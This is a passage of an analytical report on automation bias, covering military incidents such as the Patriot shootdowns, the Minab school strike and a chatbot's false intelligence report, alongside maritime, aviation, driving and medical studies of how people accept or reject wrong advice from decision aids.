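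The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high.) The researchers interpreted the cadets' response as good calibration, and it was reasonable, since a tested system should normally be better. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so although the cadets took account of such claims, the result does not show that they could judge whether a claim was true.

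#### Did cadets also reject good advice?

The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. It concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. This conclusion probably rests on a flawed count.

Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and the advice was right in about half of these, or about 258. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. This count probably includes every round in which the advice was right and the cadet kept her first answer, even if that answer already matched the AI's. Otherwise, cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

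The number of rounds supports this reading. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved the AI, so about 524 of these rounds should have involved it, close to the 516 in the analysis. If the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, as the paper says they did, the total should have been far smaller. The study therefore gives good evidence about how often people followed wrong advice but very little about algorithm aversion.

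The same problem may have made the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the public probably gave fewer right first answers. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the public's correct answers and 10 per cent of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because the easier rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not.

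### From the classroom to operations

Another limit of the comparison is that the surveys took place three years apart, and AI chatbots spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but whether people accept advice from an AI might well depend on the mistakes they have since seen AI make. The samples also differed, as the public sample came from nine countries and the cadets all attended one American academy.

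The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course to volunteer, and 44.6 per cent completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Those who took part may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than those who did not. The task took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. It also tested only errors of commission. Participants could not reconsider their answer when no advice arrived, so the study could not show whether cadets would miss a threat because an aid failed to flag it.

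Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) made the result sound more definite. Its headline implies that the researchers tested a training course, but they compared two existing groups. The article also describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, whereas participants read a one-line identification that the researchers had written. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

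There is much less evidence from people already in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) and a survey experiment in the US military by Lushenko (2025). Kahn and colleagues report that these participants trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and supervise it. Such attitudes poorly predict what people do when an aid contradicts them, as the near-identical trust scores of cadets and civilians show.

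Experiments with serving personnel also tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of when infantry soldiers fire on friendly or enemy targets, had twelve participants. In a study published in 2022, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared a reliable target-identification aid with an unreliable one among 22 drone operators. The researchers wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust in later experiments, but the effect was smaller than they had expected. Operators' trust may respond only weakly to reliability, or the estimate may be imprecise because the sample was so small. Even if every operator tries both aids, a difference must be fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations, for a study of 22 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

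Soldiers also work under orders, which none of these experiments reproduced. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might then follow a wrong recommendation despite doubting it, and a test of her own judgment would not predict that error.

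## Military accidents, near misses and the pace of adoption

Researchers cannot run experiments in which a wrong answer kills someone, so much of the evidence about reliance in combat comes from accident investigations. Investigators reconstruct the loss of a friendly aircraft minute by minute, but nobody writes a report when an operator accepts a correct recommendation. Accident reports can therefore show how reliance goes wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

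### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at threats. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two of its modes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to respond.

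Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all. Between those dates, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The battery was still waiting for equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. West Point cadets often rejected a wrong label when they could see enough of the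 aircraft, but the Patriot crew had only radar data and the missing reply. Both seemed to support the computer's classification, and the crew approved the launch.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, studied the shootdowns. According to later accounts that draw on his work, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone readied them. On 2 April, the system showed a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and its missiles destroyed the F/A-18. If this account is right, the new safeguard failed because readying the launchers in automatic mode was enough to make the battery fire.

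In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found a series of human and machine failures, and judged the system's operating philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. It also noted that real targets had been rare, with nine ballistic-missile attacks compared with some 41,000 coalition flights. Even if the system recognised all nine missiles, it could still produce more false alarms than correct detections by occasionally mistaking a friendly flight for a missile.

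| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

A system that classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly would still be wrong in about four of every five alarms.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the operators' trust partly to rote training drills and partly to the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. But that success was in doubt. In 1992, the US General Accounting Office found the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The Patriot may have succeeded in some of the others, but the Army had much less proof of reliability than the system's reputation suggested.

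Giving operators more control, the obvious remedy after the war, would not have been enough by itself, since an operator had approved the launch against the Tornado. Operators also need time and some information that does not come from the system's own classification of the target.

### The USS *Vincennes*

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as the Patriot, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain that the Navy leaves more of the decision to its crews. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft even when the system could do so automatically. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

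The system correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing after take-off and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

The sailors could have checked the altitude, but this was difficult because the ship's large shared screens did not display it. They had to read it on smaller screens and compare successive figures to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The commander of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, was tracking the same aircraft and had concluded that it was no threat. On the *Vincennes*, nobody corrected the wrong reading before it reached the captain, who had only minutes to decide and gave the order to fire.

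Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the accident as a case of bias against automation, but the evidence for this is thin. The crew seem to have misread the system's data under stress, rather than read them correctly and distrusted them. One document cited as evidence that the Navy trained crews to be sceptical is a manual from 1991, three years after the accident. More trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who believed it showed a descending aircraft, but a display that made the climb obvious might have. The Navy later funded a large research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

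### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

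In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also knew the system was new and thought it unreliable. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come within its range.

Petrov's first reason, that the satellites reported only five missiles, can be strong evidence of a false alarm even for someone who doesn't know how often the satellites fail. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. Someone who had thought the two equally likely before counting the missiles should now put the chance of an attack at about 2 per cent. Petrov recalled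 being much less sure that it was a false alarm.

Petrov's decision was reasonable when he made it because he could check the satellite warning against independent knowledge of what a nuclear attack would probably look like. The Patriot crew had little such knowledge to help them recognize a plausible but wrong classification.

It is unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war, since the officer's superiors would have decided on any response. They later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly during the alarm. Engineers dealt with the fault by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, so that officers would rely less on intuition in future alarms.

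### The Chinese ship's cargo

In September 2026, CNN reported a more recent false alarm that began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN's account, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

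The military prepared to intercept the ship, and by the time officials decided to look at the underlying intelligence, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributes the details about the personnel and aircraft to four sources, while BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes them to two. The officials discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

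The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The analyst knew that the identification came from a chatbot, but officers who received the finished report saw a document in a format they normally trusted and had no obvious reason to go back to the manifest. They may also have assumed that somebody had already checked the report. That assumption can let an error pass through a chain of reviewers who could each have caught it.

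CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may not matter much, because a former official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Why the officials looked again matters more. If a rule required them to check the evidence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, although dangerously late. If one of them happened to be suspicious, the next false report might well go undetected. It would also be harder to hear about, because a false report doesn't become known as a near miss if nobody checks it.

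It is unclear whether procedures changed afterwards. According to BOL News, officials said parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards and share no framework for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Later reports put the number of children killed at 123 or more. The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran had done it. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

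#### An out-of-date record

The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

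The *New York Times* reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's chronology, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The staff's images may have been older than reported, or not detailed enough to show them.

#### The part that AI played

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and plan targets. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that officials told Bloomberg the military had entered the school into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. If the officials are right, AI-enabled software helped select the school. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed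 this.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school on its own, and that the wrong classification was already in the data. Maven combines many functions, so it is also hard to tell whether the recommendation came from a language model, a simpler ranking program or planners using the software. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told an NDTV conference that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI, but he cited no findings from the inquiry.

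Staff may also have relied on Maven to do something it was not designed for. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, those staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although Maven was not designed to check for such problems. This would be an error of omission, which improving Maven's ordinary recommendations would not have prevented.

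The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners put a military target at the wrong address and outdated databases failed to reveal the error. At Minab, the officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians. Nobody can yet say whether the strike would have gone ahead if staff had relied less on Maven but had been just as short of time.

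#### What happened afterwards

Hindustan Times reports that Palantir built new tools to recheck intelligence and flag reasons for rejecting a target. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An apparent over-reliance on AI was therefore addressed partly by using more AI. This could work if the new checks use separate evidence, such as recent images or the analysts' notes from 2019. A program that only searched the main database for contradictions would have found none, because the database consistently recorded the site as an IRGC facility.

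A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said that the report had been nearly complete for months but that senior officials meant to delay it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was still going on. Until the report appears, the account of how staff used Maven depends on unnamed officials and documents that outsiders cannot check.

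### The pull towards adoption

These events took place while the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" that aimed to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes his promise to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States could otherwise lose its lead over China.

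At this scale, many errors can go unnoticed even if users miss only a small share of them. If one in a hundred of the three million staff asked a model one question a day and 2 per cent of the answers were wrong, it would give 600 wrong answers a day. Users who caught nine in ten of them would still miss 60. Most of these would probably be harmless, but the case of the Chinese ship shows that a single error can spread far.

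The military also adopts new models quickly. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose model Claude was running in Maven during the Iran war, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the armed forces had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems despite the resulting ban, and had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days is hardly enough for users to learn where a model fails. They may carry over their trust from the previous model, even if the new one makes different mistakes.

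A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco described an Army corps that used Maven to match, with about 20 people, the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. These figures show why Maven is appealing, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified. A staff that is 99 per cent smaller also has far fewer people who might notice that a target is a school.

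Unless accuracy improves, more strikes mean more mistakes. If a military wrongly identifies 1 per cent of its targets, it hits one wrong site in an attack on 100 targets and ten in an attack on 1,000. To hit only one wrong site in the larger attack, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1 per cent while working ten times as fast.

### Speed and nominal review

Commanders have a serious argument for speed. If a staff takes too long to approve a strike on a missile launcher, the launcher may move, and its missile may then kill the people the staff was trying to protect. Planners of the first assault on Iran wanted to paralyse its forces before they could respond, which required hitting many targets at once. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI helps personnel process vast amounts of data quickly while humans retain final authority over what to attack and when.

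Critics doubt that this final authority means much under pressure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot both keep their present standard of oversight and select targets at machine speed. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Besides the risk of misidentified buildings, Summers fears that faster targeting will leave no time to consider whether a lawful strike on a correctly identified commander might alienate an ally or a local population.

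Whether human review is a formality depends less on the pace of the strikes than on how much time reviewers get beforehand. Staff prepare many of the targets in advance and work in parallel, so a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not mean that each target gets only 86 seconds of review. If 25 reviewers each worked eight hours a day and split 1,000 proposed targets between them, they could spend an average of 12 minutes on each target and finish in a day.

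| Days before the attack | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 24 minutes |
| 1 | 12 minutes |

A reviewer with two hours might order a new satellite image or search a second database, while one with 12 minutes can probably do little more than confirm that the file is complete. Cooper's statement would be true in both cases, because a human approves every target. Judging it requires knowing how many people reviewed the first day's targets, how long they had, and how many targets they rejected.

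Short reviews are particularly risky if people are already used to accepting AI output. In March 2026, Defense One applied research on "cognitive surrender" to military analysts, and quoted a warning that AI can discourage experienced ones from following the hunches they need to spot rare exceptions. The article also said the research showed that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong, which the experiments did not establish. A reviewer with 12 minutes is more likely to miss an error than to notice it and accept it anyway.

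Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. This weakens the claim that the number of targets struck justifies a higher risk of mistakes. It doesn't show that slower targeting would have achieved more, because the war may have gone badly for other reasons.

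The argument for speed is also much stronger for some decisions than for others. A Patriot crew facing a real ballistic missile has only minutes to stop it. The school in Minab, by contrast, had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years, so planners could have updated the record long before the war began. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments should remain human and to use the same technology to strengthen oversight, but he does not ask armed forces to give up AI for targeting. For fixed targets, planners could use some of the hours Maven saves to check what is there.

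## Ships, cockpits, hospitals and public services

The record of the school in Minab stayed wrong for years, and the targeting software did not flag the error. Wrong outputs in civilian work can also stay hidden for a long time, though some show up within seconds. How long an error stays hidden largely determines whether users lose trust in an aid or keep following it when it is wrong.

| Setting | When a wrong output usually becomes obvious | What users tend to do |
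|---|---|---|
| Ship's position on the open sea | Hours later, near land | Keep following it |
| Driver assistance | Seconds before a crash, or during it | Watch the road less |
| Diagnostic advice | Days to years later, if at all | Accept much of it |
| Drug alerts | Immediately, if the alert is pointless | Override most of them |
| Child-welfare risk score | Months later, if at all | Depends on what else they can see |

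This is only a rough guide, because an error can become obvious quickly and still be too late to correct. A driver whose car fails to recognise a lorry will find out very soon, but perhaps not in time to brake.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading but does not account for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates, while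 wind and sea pushed the ship slowly to the west.

At 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew was off course for more than 34 hours without noticing, though the times it gives show that the signal was lost about 33 and a half hours before the grounding. The ship drifted sideways at an average of only half a mile an hour while travelling forward at about 14.

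The receiver signaled the fault with a one-second chirp, then showed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the codes meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have triggered a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one.

#### Checks that used the same data

The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They did so, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the screen.

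The autopilot's position alarm had a similar weakness. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded if they were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and compass data and gave almost identical results, so the alarm stayed silent. Earlier GPS problems had set off this alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump. The officers therefore had some reason to expect that a fault would be obvious, and they probably took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

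The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the buoy his radar picked up at about 19:00. The buoy probably marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the shipping lane, so the ship must already have been many miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately checking one system against the other.

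#### Evidence near land

The chief officer mistook an object on the radar for the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lane. It had appeared at about the time, distance and bearing he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its planned route. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships in the lane could not normally see, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He had set his radar to a range of six miles, and a range of twelve would have shown him Nantucket. The depth alarm could have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set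 to zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres.

On the open sea, the officers missed the error because they did not use Loran-C properly. Near land, the second officer came across contrary evidence without having to look for it, but still believed the screen. More evidence would not necessarily have helped him, since he thought the radar might have failed to pick up the missing buoy.

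The NTSB suggested that, because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, the officers no longer thought they needed a second source of position. In its statement of probable cause, it blamed the cruise line's poor training and the design of the bridge equipment as well as the officers.

### Adviser or trigger in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have to notice when two aircraft are on course to pass dangerously close to each other. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) had participants in a simulation make this judgement either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when its advice was right, and made more errors when its advice was wrong. The more reliable aid had a larger effect on their answers and speed, and they trusted it more.

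The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one total reaches a threshold. Suppose a controller needs 10 units of evidence, and her screen supplies 2 units a second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. Without an aid, she will answer correctly after 5 seconds. Wrong advice from an aid can affect her in different ways.

| Effect of the wrong advice | Right answer reaches 10 | Wrong answer reaches 10 | Result |
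|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds | Right |
| Makes her doubt what she sees (2 units a second become 1.5) | 6.7 seconds | 10.0 seconds | Right, but slower |
| Counts as evidence itself (1 unit a second becomes 2.5) | 5.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds | Wrong |

In the second row, the aid is an adviser, and the controller still decides from what is on her screen. In the third, the advice also counts directly as evidence for an answer. Strickland and colleagues found that people mostly treated the 75 per cent aid as an adviser, but used the 95 per cent aid's advice directly as evidence. People who trusted the aid more let it influence them more directly. When participants resisted wrong advice, they took longer than they did without an aid, as in the second row.

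It can be reasonable to let a very reliable aid influence an answer directly. If an aid is equally reliable whichever answer it gives, its advice favours that answer by 19 to 1 when it is right 95 per cent of the time, but by only 3 to 1 when it is right 75 per cent of the time. A sensible air traffic controller would therefore give the first aid much more weight. But in some of the 5 per cent of cases where that aid is wrong, she may give the wrong answer faster and have less time to notice anything odd. She might not learn of the mistake until minutes later, when the aircraft come close to each other.

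### Drivers and pilots

#### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Autopilot acts instead of advising, so it is not strictly a decision aid, but its users face much the same problem of when to rely on it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, which happened in 2016. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and he died in the collision.

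In the weeks before the crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he got absorbed in emails and calls and missed exits. He had no bad experience on the drive to make him more careful. At 70 miles an hour, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and react will travel about 60 metres before doing anything. If the system fails to detect an obstacle closer than that, the driver cannot react in time, however obvious the error is.

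US road-safety regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers did not have to take any training. The regulators began investigating the update four months later.

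The problem can also affect people employed to monitor the automation. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Shift Magazine (2021) quotes Bruce Landsberg, a member of the NTSB, as saying, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time, and therein lies the problem."

#### Air France Flight 447

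Even an obvious failure can confuse the people who have to respond to it. On 1 June 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and it crashed into the sea.

The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, and the aircraft warned them of the stall. But according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, so many alerts appeared that the crew found it extremely difficult to understand what was happening. Pilots also had little practice in recognising stalls, because the aircraft's automation normally prevented them. After the accident, some critics argued that this protection had weakened pilots' flying skills, a concern that the Polish colonoscopy study later raised about doctors.

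The crew of the *Royal Majesty* needed a much clearer warning, but simply adding alarms in response could make accidents like that of Flight 447 more likely. Flight 447's crew had plenty of warnings but needed to know which one mattered.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A wrong diagnosis can look plausible for days or years, so doctors often have to judge advice without timely feedback. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the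 six recommendations.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). This understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If that group did as well as the other on those cases, it must have averaged only about 62 per cent on the three cases with wrong advice, both in reasoning score and in correct diagnoses. Wrong advice would then have lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points and the rate of correct diagnoses by about 29.

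Both groups in the trial received AI advice, so it does not show that these physicians would have done better without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. The sample was also small. The results cover 44 participants, although the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

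The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study, in which 223 health professionals performed a simulated diagnostic task. They were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than at baseline. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, since someone who is right half the time cannot be right ten times as often. Multiplying that person's odds by ten would raise their accuracy from 50 to 91 per cent.

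#### Experience

An earlier mammography study gives clearer evidence on the effect of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the results in that proportion.

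| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 70 per cent of the time. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists did worse, and the very experienced ones did barely better.

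The inexperienced group seems to have had almost no ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Their answers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and wrong about 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have differed from the suggestion, or been ones they would have given anyway. The very experienced group did distinguish between good and bad suggestions, but still answered wrongly in more than half of the cases with bad ones.

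These figures probably exaggerate the risk in ordinary practice. The researchers made the system look flawless at first and then made it wrong 30 per cent of the time, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But feedback in a hospital is slow, so a radiologist might trust a poor system for longer.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, cites research from Taiwan in which the most junior readers also gained the most from AI, so hospitals shouldn't necessarily keep it away from junior doctors. The people who benefit most from correct advice may be the least able to reject wrong advice, as one would expect if both depend on how much they already know.

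### Alerts that doctors ignore

A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from one program and dismiss nearly every warning from another. Many hospital systems display an alert when a doctor prescribes drugs that could interact or a dose that could be too high. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts.

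Doctors can often see immediately that an alert is pointless. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may already have ordered the blood test the alert recommends. Each pointless alert gives doctors a reason to pay less attention to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline in attention "alert fatigue".

A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are ignoring useful warnings. If a doctor receives 200 alerts in a month and 10 concern a real danger, the doctor could override 180 and still heed all 10.

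| How she chooses which alerts to override | Real dangers she dismisses |
|---|---|
| She recognises pointless alerts and overrides only those | 0 of 10 |
| She overrides at random | About 9 of 10 |

Her override rate is 90 per cent in both cases. To find out which description fits her better, a hospital would have to review the alerts she overrode and what happened to the patients.

A doctor's own experience is a poor guide to whether she should follow an aid's alerts. She notices a pointless alert within seconds, but if she overrides a correct one, the patient may develop kidney damage weeks later and go to a different doctor. Because she sees far more of the aid's errors than of her own, she can become steadily more confident in ignoring alerts that would sometimes have prevented harm.

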